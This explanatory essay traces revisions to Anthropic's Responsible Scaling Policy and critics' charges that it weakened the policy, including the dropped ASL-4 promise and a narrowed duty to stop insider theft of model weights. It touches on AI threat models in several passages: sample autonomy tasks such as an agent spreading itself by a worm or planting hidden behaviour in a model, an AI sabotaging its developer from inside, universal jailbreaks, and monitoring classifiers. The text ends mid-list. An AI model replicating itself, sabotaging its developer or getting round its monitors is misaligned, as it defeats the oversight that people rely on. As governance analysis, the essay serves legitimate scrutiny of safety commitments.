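# The charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy

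## What the policy promised in 2023 and how it can be changed

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy in which Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, sets out how it will keep those models from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic published the first version, v1.0, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The current version, v3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Critics charge that Anthropic quietly weakened the policy in these revisions by replacing firm commitments with flexible ones.

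The charge combines three claims that need separate tests. The first is that the commitments became weaker, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions. The second is that Anthropic made the changes quietly, which depends on when and how fully the company disclosed them. The third and most serious is that Anthropic relaxed rules just when it was about to break them. Critics usually cite 14 May 2025, when the company narrowed its duty to protect its models against insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. One claim can be true and another false, since a company can openly announce a serious weakening or make a trivial edit without announcing it. The evidence is also uneven, because the wording and dates are public but the motives are not.

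### The if-then design

Anthropic (2023) limited v1.0 to catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk counted only if an AI model would directly cause the devastation and it would not happen without the model. Anthropic thought this could happen if people misused a model, for instance to build a biological weapon, or if a model spread and acted on its own against its designers' intent.

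Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that the US government applies to work with dangerous pathogens. Each level described what a model could do and the safeguards it would therefore require. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to be useful, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model, a promise it has since dropped.

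The policy required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures covered training and storing a model, because a thief who copies the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) can run it without the developer's safeguards. At ASL-3, attackers without state backing had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states had to be unable to steal them without significant expense. Deployment measures covered use of the model inside and outside the company. Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get help with a catastrophic attack from it.

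In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It designed the tests to trigger early, and aimed for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute between a positive test and the ability that worried it. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model in training should not have been able to become dangerous before a test gave warning.

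If a test triggered and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and analyse the risk, and the next step depended on the result:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before it resumed.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
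- If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its senior managers would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised that if a model already on the market proved more capable than tests had shown, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

These steps rested on a general commitment to stop scaling, hold back new models, or do both if Anthropic became able to scale faster than it could meet the safety requirements of the relevant level. By scaling, Anthropic meant any broad increase in the capabilities of its systems. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of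 the RSP and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. In a footnote to v1.0, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the background when judging how much risk a model added, because a competitor's dangerous model did not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. The company gave up the unilateral form of the pause commitment in 2026.

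The original commitment was strict, but it allowed Anthropic to end a pause either by building the safeguards or by concluding that its test had been too cautious and replacing it through a formal update. An amendment made under pressure from an upcoming model therefore does not in itself breach the 2023 policy, and should be judged on whether the reasons for it are sound.

### Why make such a promise, and who enforces it

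Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a public goal as a "forcing function" that makes it easier to find people and budget for safety work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. The company counts this effect among the RSP's past successes. Anthropic also hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies, and governments have taken up the idea to some degree. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

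Nobody outside the company enforces the RSP itself. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as voluntary when announcing v3.0, and under v3.4 the company uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from the policy or go beyond it. Inside the company, responsibility falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee who under v1.0 had to report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. Since v2.0, which took effect in October 2024, the company has also committed to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

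Under v2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and they also resolved any unintended ambiguity in the text. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted online that month, argued that the process amounted to little more than these two people deciding, and proposed strong third-party auditing instead. An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could currently carry out such an audit. A member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, partly disagreed, saying that METR's capacity was limited but that AI companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck.

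Because no one enforces the policy, the remaining checks are Anthropic's own disclosures and complaints from outsiders. When Anthropic released v2.0, it listed on its website four areas in which it had fallen short of the letter of v1.0, including a round of tests it finished three days late, and judged that all four posed minimal risk. Outsiders can look for lapses by comparing the policy with Anthropic's published test results, but unclear wording makes this harder. The October 2024 critique accused the company of misdescribing one of v1.0's thresholds in a test report. Its author withdrew the accusation after a commenter went through the passages and found confusing language but no clear change of policy.

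### Less strict and less specific

Critics have alleged that the policy became weaker in two senses. The first is that a commitment became less strict, meaning that the new wording permits something the old wording forbade. For example, Anthropic had promised to test for accumulated improvements every three months, and the October 2024 revision extended the interval to six. Nobody disputes that this made the commitment less strict, only whether the change was justified. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had pushed its teams into frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

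A commitment becomes less specific when its new wording leaves more room to argue about what counts as keeping it. In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling would affect test results. Its practice might have become more or less careful afterwards, but a reader of the policy could no longer tell which, because the policy no longer gave a number that Anthropic could be shown to have missed.

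There is a reasonable case for less specific rules. Anthropic wrote in v2.0 that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer, which is plausible, since the company had also admitted that its tests in one area were never explicitly designed to establish one. One participant in the October 2024 discussion first objected to the vaguer security rules but later accepted them, reasoning that nobody yet knew which protections would matter most and that binding promises to build particular ones would waste effort. The same commenter added that strong versions of such general commitments require outside auditing. This seems right, because less specific rules leave more to the people who interpret them, and at Anthropic those people work for the company.

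### Who can change the policy

Anthropic presented v1.0 as a policy it would revise, and compared the work to building an aeroplane in flight. It expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. It reserved a "substantial loosening" for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen the policy only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible.

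In v2.0, a footnote replaced this clause and set a lower bar. Anthropic could now reduce its required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate. The footnote no longer mentioned a rogue state or required Anthropic to consult governments beforehand. The October 2024 critique accepted the idea behind the footnote but called for Anthropic to commit to a much blunter public warning if it ever invoked the footnote.

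The procedure for ordinary amendments has changed less. Under v1.0, the board of directors had to approve updates after consulting the LTBT, and Anthropic did not specify who could propose them. Since v2.0, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes and the board approves them, again in consultation with the LTBT. The same two officials also decide whether the company has complied with the policy. The trust cannot veto changes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports, the periodic assessments introduced in v3.0, but did not change its role in amendments. Its main influence is indirect, through its power to elect most of the directors.

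### When the public learns of a change

In v1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to record any updates in the document "before they are implemented". In v2.0 it promised to update the public version "before any changes take effect" and to list the differences in a change log, and v2.1 repeated this rule word for word. Anthropic loosened the timing requirement in v3.0, in February 2026, which required it to share a new version "prior to or on its effective date". v3.4 has the same wording.

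In practice the difference is small. The older rules set no minimum notice period, so posting a new version an hour before it took effect would have satisfied them. Still, the commitment became less strict, and it concerns how openly Anthropic changes its policy, which is what critics complain about. Anthropic announced v3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect.

None of these rules requires Anthropic to draw attention to a change. The company can comply fully by posting a new file and adding a line to the log, even if hardly anyone notices. It could therefore have kept its publication promise and still have acted quietly. Whether it acted quietly depends on how much an attentive reader could have learned at the time.

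Readers can trace changes to the policy on the updates page of Anthropic's website, which links to every version and gives a dated summary of each revision. The change log at the end of the policy records what changed and often why. Some versions also have a redline, a copy that marks every altered word.

| Version | Effective date | Redline on the updates page | How Anthropic describes the version |
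|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Not applicable | Initial version |
| v2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No | More flexible and nuanced approach |
| v2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No | Minor updates to thresholds |
| v2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | Minor revision on insiders |
| v3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No | Comprehensive rewrite |
| v3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | Minor updates, mostly clarifications |
| v3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | New powers for the LTBT |
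| v3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | Revised chemical and biological weapons threshold |
| v3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | Five changes, mainly to Risk Reports |

The missing redlines for v2.0 and v3.0 matter less than they might seem to, because both versions were rewritten from top to bottom and a redline that marks nearly everything wouldn't help readers. Readers have to rely on the change log for those versions, and its quality varies. The v2.0 entry lists the changes one by one, with reasons. The v3.0 entry is two sentences and a link to the announcement, and it doesn't mention that the publication rule had changed.

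Since 2026, Anthropic has kept part of its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals it has completed or meaningfully modified, which do not appear in the RSP's change log. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report.

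The updates page and the change log do not always match. For v2.1, which has no redline, the summary on the updates page includes new thresholds and a new general commitment to reconsider them whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. Only the change log includes Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier promise to define each safety level in advance.

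## The October 2024 rewrite and the dropped promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic dropped the promise to define ASL-4 in v2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, and explained the decision five and a half months later, in March 2025. v2.0 also changed nearly every other working rule of v1.0. Anthropic announced the rewrite itself publicly in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which presented v2.0 as a significant update and said the company was keeping its core commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

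### What changed, and Anthropic's reasons

The change log that Anthropic attached to v2.0 has eleven headings, most of them with a reason. The main changes were these:

| Subject | v1.0 | v2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular full tests | Every three months | After six months of accumulated improvements | Three months left too little time for thorough tests |
| Safety margin | Sixfold buffer in effective compute | Informal forecasts of future test results | The science cannot yet support a precise buffer |
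| Effort to draw out a model's abilities | Techniques costing up to 1% of training | Whatever a realistic attacker could manage | Specific methods go out of date |
| Choice of tests | Fixed in advance | Staff argue that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Lists of particular measures | Criteria that Anthropic must show it meets | Knowledge of risks and safeguards will improve |
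| Autonomous replication | Triggers ASL-3 | Triggers more testing and preparation | These abilities do not need ASL-3 safeguards |
| Automated AI research | No ASL-3 threshold | New threshold, with ASL-3 security as a minimum | AI could advance too fast for anyone to evaluate it |

Anthropic also added checks. Before a decision on a model, staff now had to argue either in a Capability Report that the model was far enough below the thresholds, or in a Safeguards Report that its protections were good enough. The board and the LTBT would receive these reports before deployment, and the public would get summaries. Anthropic promised to consult outside experts while developing its assessments, to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to let staff report breaches anonymously. Under these additions, more people would see more evidence than under v1.0, although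 none of them lets an outsider block a release.

The change log does not mention that v2.0 dropped the promise to keep enough money in hand for a pause. The company instead promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. Version 2.0 still included a duty to pause. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not yet provide it, the company would not train another model of equal or greater ability until it could. In the meantime, the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim protections for the existing model if these gave the same level of assurance.

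### A model that passes the autonomy tests

The rewrite most clearly loosened the rule on autonomous replication. In v1.0, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. They included building a simple worm to spread a language model agent across poorly secured machines and planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the ASL-3 threshold if it passed half the tasks.

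If a model passed three of the five, v1.0 would require Anthropic to switch on its ASL-3 containment measures or pause training, unless it found that the tests had been too cautious. Anthropic could not deploy the model without the ASL-3 deployment measures.

Under v2.0, the same model has reached a "checkpoint". Anthropic must test it for the full AI research threshold, describe the safeguards for that threshold in more detail and publish an update on its progress. Anthropic "aims" to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model reaches the checkpoint. It does not have to pause, and it may deploy the model with ASL-2 safeguards if it can rule out all the actual thresholds.

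The AI research threshold is much higher. A model reaches it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Each year, computing power grew 4.2-fold, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, and techniques applied after the main training run gave a further threefold gain. The acceleration threshold is two years of that growth in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

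Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared AI companies' safety practices for his project AI Lab Watch, questioned this number in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He pointed out that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast, to supply all of the acceleration. He also warned that a company that waits to observe a 1,000-fold increase in one year will be moving even faster by then. Anthropic's definition partly addresses this concern because it also counts a projected increase.

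Anthropic defends the change by saying that it had chosen the replication threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats. The 2023 text partly supports this. Anthropic wrote there that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive on its own in the real world or to get past even simple security, and that the main danger was theft by a malicious or careless person. There is also no sign that a model was about to cross the threshold. Stein-Perlman, though critical of how Anthropic had reported its autonomy tests, said the company had not crossed it.

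The old 50% threshold was also less firm than it sounds. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially. The commenter who persuaded Stein-Perlman to withdraw his accusation about the test report read the threshold as applying to a whole class of two-to-eight-hour tasks, of which the five were a sample. Five tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, since a model that could pass 60% of all such tasks would still score below 50% on a five-task test about one time in three, assuming its results on each task were independent.

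### How six months can become seven and a half

Under v2.0, Anthropic "routinely" does a preliminary check of whether a model needs a full assessment. A model needs one if effective compute has grown fourfold since the last full assessment, or if six months of improvements have accumulated. But the policy doesn't specify how often to do the preliminary checks.

Stein-Perlman pointed out that this lets Anthropic start a full assessment more than six months after the last one. If Anthropic checks a model five and a half months after its last full assessment, six months have not passed and nothing further happens. If the next check is at seven and a half months, the full assessment only starts then. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update disagreed, saying the policy already required a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman was right about the wording. The closest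 v2.0 comes to a deadline is that testing should "ideally" finish within about a month of the trigger, and in his example Anthropic would miss that target without breaking a rule.

He did not think Anthropic meant to exploit the gap, and he agreed that the company surely intended six months as a maximum. He said his main complaint was that such wording made it hard to state what Anthropic had promised when he compared it with other companies. He invited Anthropic to say plainly that it would run a full assessment at least every six months, but the wording in v2.1 is unchanged.

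### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

The four lapses that Anthropic published alongside v2.0 were these:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy, which one reading of v1.0 required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
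- Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

v2.0 made the rule easier to keep for three of the four lapses. Anthropic doubled the interval, stopped fixing the tests in advance and dropped the numerical buffer. For the fourth, weak test methods, it changed its practice instead and began to track the gaps systematically. This is some evidence that Anthropic adjusts its rules to fit what it finds practical, but poor evidence of concealment, since the company published the lapses itself and linked them to the changes.

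Anthropic's account of the third lapse, however, was too favourable. The company judged that there was a low risk it had substantially underestimated its models' abilities. Stein-Perlman replied by quoting its own report on Claude 3 Opus, in which the testers said they expected that they had substantially underestimated the model's abilities. The Anthropic employee then said, more carefully, that the underestimate was significant but the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to show them crossing. Stein-Perlman had already accepted this in his post.

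### From listed safeguards to arguments

In v1.0, Anthropic named many of the measures ASL-3 would involve. World-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic trying to get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic would keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, sweep its premises for intrusions and give staff access to the weights only through managed interfaces. Under v2.0, Anthropic must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get such help consistently, but the policy sets no minimum hours of testing and no pass mark.

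Several of the old measures, including sweeps of the premises and research tools that give no direct access to the weights, reappeared on Anthropic's updates page in a non-binding description of planned ASL-3 safeguards. Stein-Perlman had overlooked this page when he first complained about the lost detail, and he praised it once he remembered it. But the measures were no longer binding, so Anthropic could depart from them without amending the policy. He also noted that Anthropic had promised to publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 security measures it had put in place, after the research organisation RAND released a study of model security. RAND published the study in May 2024, but Anthropic never published the list.

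SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, charged that v2.0 was weaker and vaguer than v1.0. Stein-Perlman agreed that the autonomy and AI research threshold was much higher and that the ASL-3 deployment rules were weaker. He did not think the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had really weakened, except perhaps for moderately sophisticated groups, and he saw no weakening in the security rules. He agreed that v2.0 was vaguer, but thought SaferAI had overstated how precise v1.0 was.

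Stein-Perlman's verdict on security was too lenient. Another commenter had helped to change his mind about the vaguer rules by arguing that v2.0 was more specific about which attackers Anthropic must stop. But v2.0 also covers fewer attackers. In v1.0, Anthropic had promised that states would be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense". In v2.0, it excluded from the ASL-3 Security Standard both state programmes that specifically target the company and one narrow class of insiders. Anthropic presents this as a clarification in the change log.

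Once staff argue for safety case by case, much depends on who judges the argument. A commenter in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a separate discussion of the rewrite, called the new version "almost maximally flexible" and objected that the chief executive, who reviews the evidence, has a strong incentive to deploy. The commenter also wished Anthropic had been more open about weakening the policy. That complaint about presentation is fair, because Anthropic disclosed most of the changes but introduced them to the public as improvements.

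Stein-Perlman, who wanted outside audits, suggested that Anthropic could at least commit to giving METR better access before deployment and let it publish its findings. The METR member in the discussion listed less demanding options, such as having an outsider review a company's draft policy, go through a checklist of good testing practice or observe from inside the company. In METR's view, it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that no outside body could do anything useful.

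### When a rival is reckless

The old and new exception clauses differ most when the danger comes from an ordinary competitor. Suppose another company releases a poorly safeguarded model that can help novices make biological weapons, but no global catastrophe is imminent. Under v1.0, Anthropic would have had to follow its rules, because the exception covered only an extreme emergency. Under v2.0, it could lower its safeguards, on the reasoning that doing so would add little to the existing risk.

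Stein-Perlman thought this reasoning confused a company that stays behind the leaders, which may add little risk, with one that tries to win the race to keep reckless rivals from winning, which may add a great deal. The second company would have to argue that its effort lowers the total risk. The public warning he wanted in that case could include the number of casualties Anthropic expected to cause per year.

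Anthropic staff have since said that the policy always contained this exception. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by one of them from February 2026, says the text always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is accurate for v2.0 but overstates v1.0, which had a much narrower emergency clause.

### The promise to define ASL-4

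In v1.0, Anthropic promised that before it trained any ASL-3 model, it would define the abilities that make a model ASL-4 and the "warning sign" tests that would detect them. The definitions were needed because a company training an ASL-3 model cannot otherwise tell whether the model has reached ASL-4.

The promise is absent from v2.0. Anthropic instead wrote that it was working on the thresholds for ASL-4, would add them to the policy, and would test any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against them before deployment. This commitment was weaker because the deadline moved from before training to before deployment, and Anthropic no longer had to set out the tests in advance. The change log does not mention this change. At least one reader asked in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post whether Anthropic had removed the requirement.

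Anthropic explained the change in the change log for v2.1, on 31 March 2025. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and that it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This reads like a new decision, but Anthropic had published the policy without the promise on 15 October, 167 days before it acknowledged the removal. The acknowledgment came 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

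Anthropic's reason has some merit, as the thresholds in v2.1 show:

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards under v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 deployment and security expected, details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security, plus a written case on misaligned goals |
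| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, plus a written case expected |

The two thresholds numbered 4 call for different levels of security, so a single definition of an "ASL-4 model" would not suit both. But this does not explain why Anthropic could not promise to define the next threshold in each area, and the tests for it, before training a model that reached the current one.

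Anthropic had left open in v2.0 what security a model able to automate AI research would need, though it expected to require protection against theft by states, especially if the model caused a dramatic acceleration. In v2.1, it required at least that protection for AI R&D-5 but only ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4. In return, it made the written case on misaligned goals, which it had previously only expected to need, a firm requirement for AI R&D-4.

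The dropped promise became more widely known on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The journalist Garrison Lovely charged in an Obsolete article, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without first defining ASL-4. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but replied that the original promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which the policy still lacked.

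Both were partly right. Anthropic had published ASL-4 thresholds in March, and it announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards before it released the model, so it kept the weaker promise it had made in v2.0. It did not keep the 2023 promise, and because it published the thresholds only 52 days before the release, it may also have missed the "before training" deadline for them. Lovely's corrected article credits a redline linked from the updates page with disclosing the change, but the explanation had been in the v2.1 change log since March, as a commenter told him. He was right that the updates page's summary of v2.1 left it out.

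Lovely argued that Anthropic should clearly flag any change important enough to need the LTBT's approval. The trust doesn't approve changes, but Anthropic must consult it on all of them, so a workable version of his rule would cover every amendment. Anthropic never added the promised details of its ASL-4 safeguards to the policy as a fixed list. In v3.4, it calls specific lists of controls for future levels of ability "overly rigid" and uses the ASL labels only for protections already in place.

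## The May 2025 change to protection against insiders

Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed Anthropic's duty to protect model weights against its own staff. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), posted the next day, the AI safety researcher charged that the company had "quietly weakened" its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. His post came a day after Obsolete's article on the dropped promise to define ASL-4.

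### The old and new wording

The change is in a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets out the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The main text of both v2.1 and v2.2 lists "internal employees" among these attackers, along with terrorist organisations, organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams, and the footnote limits which employees count.

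| | v2.1, in force until 14 May 2025 | v2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders it need not stop | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definition of "sophisticated" | None | Based on access to systems that process model weights |

Under the old wording, an insider fell outside the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The new wording drops "highly" and requires only one of the two conditions. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who can ask for temporary access to them. Because the definition depends only on access, a junior researcher who can log in to the right machines is a sophisticated insider, even though an expert hacker in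 the finance department is a basic one.

The May 2025 change mainly concerns employees with access who might steal the weights for themselves, for criminals or for a rival company. The exclusion of state-compromised insiders is a smaller change than it seems, because Anthropic had already excluded state programmes that target the company by compromising its staff.

The new rule is less strict than the old one but more specific. In v2.1, Anthropic named the insiders it excluded but did not define "highly sophisticated". In v2.2, it defines the excluded group by access. The definitions still overlap, because a basic insider is someone who "does not have" access and a sophisticated insider includes anyone who "can request" it. An employee who could request access but has not done so fits both.

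### How many people the exclusion covers

If 50 people at a hypothetical firm of 1,000 have access to systems that process model weights, a rule like the one in v2.2 requires the firm to guard against the other 950. If 500 have access, the firm only has to guard against the other 500. The old rule would have covered nearly everyone in both cases.

The number of people with access also affects how easily outsiders could get access. Suppose criminals hijack the accounts of ten random employees at this firm. The chance that at least one has access is about 40% if 50 people have it, and about 99.9% if 500 do. Real criminals would pick their targets, and one hijacked account might not be enough to copy the weights, but a larger group gives them more possible targets.

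Anthropic called the change minor, which would be fair if its numbers resembled the first case, but Greenblatt suspected they resembled the second. He guessed that "systems that process model weights" covers any way of working with the weights except through a restricted interface that the company is very confident is secure. Many of Anthropic's technical staff might need more access than such an interface allows.

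Anthropic has not said how many people the exclusion covers. The v2.2 change log refers only to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4, gives the share of employees who work on security and related tasks (5.2%) but not the share with access to these systems.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that the company was probably breaking even the new rule. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres. Habryka thought that an espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's support, could extract Claude's weights from a machine there.

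Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, and later said that the May amendment dealt with Habryka's concern. Another Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls Holden, also said the scenario was out of scope. Both employees seemed to count some people at other companies as "insiders". Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100.

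Holden disputed the larger figure. He did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders in the excluded group. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the definition instead referred to systems that process the weights. On his narrower reading, the standard still covers data centre staff who can touch the machines but have no authorised access, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

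Six months after the amendment, an employee defending the policy could not explain the phrase that determines how much the amendment changed. Holden said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by access to "systems that process model weights".

### Whether theft matters at these thresholds

Anthropic argued in the change log that neither of the thresholds requiring ASL-3 security warrants protection against sophisticated insiders. The first, CBRN-3, concerns help for amateurs with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected the harm to come from many people using an unguarded model, and thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft.

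Greenblatt replied that people may steal a model for other reasons, especially as models become more valuable, and that it could then spread widely. The danger would grow as users learned to get more out of the model.

Theft of the weights is harder to undo than a jailbreak, even if Anthropic is right that jailbreaks are more likely. The company planned to strengthen its defences against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, but it cannot recall a copied file. A single thief could also supply any number of users, so the small number of employees able to steal the weights is only partly reassuring. Anthropic warned in its activation report that stolen weights could give attackers "persistent and unfettered access", which would allow the long harmful exchanges at the centre of its threat model. Greenblatt was still somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters less at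 this threshold.

Greenblatt disagreed more strongly about AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this threshold is an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which generally requires no theft. Greenblatt answered that a model at this threshold would be fast, cheap and better than humans at some tasks, so it could seriously speed up AI research, which he guessed would go about 1.5 times as fast. If a hostile or less careful developer obtained the model, the risk might rise considerably.

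Greenblatt has the stronger argument. Anthropic still requires ASL-3 security at AI R&D-4, which would make little sense if theft hardly mattered at that threshold. The disagreement did not immediately affect Claude Opus 4, which the company protected because of CBRN-3. It became more pressing by February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was "becoming increasingly difficult".

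He also pointed out that ASL-3 security has to be enough until a model reaches the next threshold. For weapons, that threshold is the ability to substantially help a state programme. For AI research, it is a dramatic acceleration of progress, which Greenblatt thought might mean research going about five times as fast. Anthropic might also be slow to measure the acceleration. Anthropic's reasons fit a model that has just crossed the first threshold much better than one about to cross the second. Greenblatt suggested that AI R&D-4 should require ASL-4 security instead.

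Another objection is that outsiders can work through insiders. Under v2.2, Anthropic must still be "highly protected" against organised cybercrime groups. Greenblatt doubted that it could be if the exclusion covered a large part of its technical staff, because such groups typically hack an insider and use that person's access. Read strictly, the amendment does not exclude this case, since the attacker is still a criminal group. But many of the defences a company needs against a hijacked account are the same ones it needs against a dishonest employee, and v2.2 no longer requires them to be good enough to stop the employee.

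Greenblatt added that staff could check the old rule more easily. Employees who understand security can ask themselves how they would steal the weights, and complain if it seems too easy. If the standard does not require the company to stop such employees, they learn much less from this exercise about whether the company is keeping its promise.

Keeping the stricter rule would have had drawbacks. Participants in the discussion of Greenblatt's post gave two examples of what strong protection against insiders can involve. A randomly chosen colleague might have to inspect all the code a researcher runs on the weights, or the company might have to cut its offices and data centres off from the internet. Either would slow down research, and a company could reasonably decide that the benefit at CBRN-3 was too small to justify that.

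### Whether Anthropic had already broken the old rule

Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 would need them. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed below CBRN-3 but improved on some tests related to biological weapons. After releasing that model, the company decided to apply stronger protections to its next leading model whether or not they proved necessary. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside experts who tested it said it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It left the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although Greenblatt doubted that anyone could rule out CBRN-3 for that model either.

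The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about weapons. To protect the weights, the company introduced more than 100 new security controls. Staff must give a reason and get a second person's approval to access the weights, and the permission is temporary. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that anyone copying such large files would take longer and be easier to catch. These controls also hinder dishonest employees, so the company had some defence against them despite the exclusion in v2.2.

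Greenblatt's suspicion of a breach rests on the order of events:

1. Once Anthropic finds that it cannot rule out an ASL-3 threshold, it must meet the ASL-3 Security Standard or use temporary measures that protect the weights equally well.
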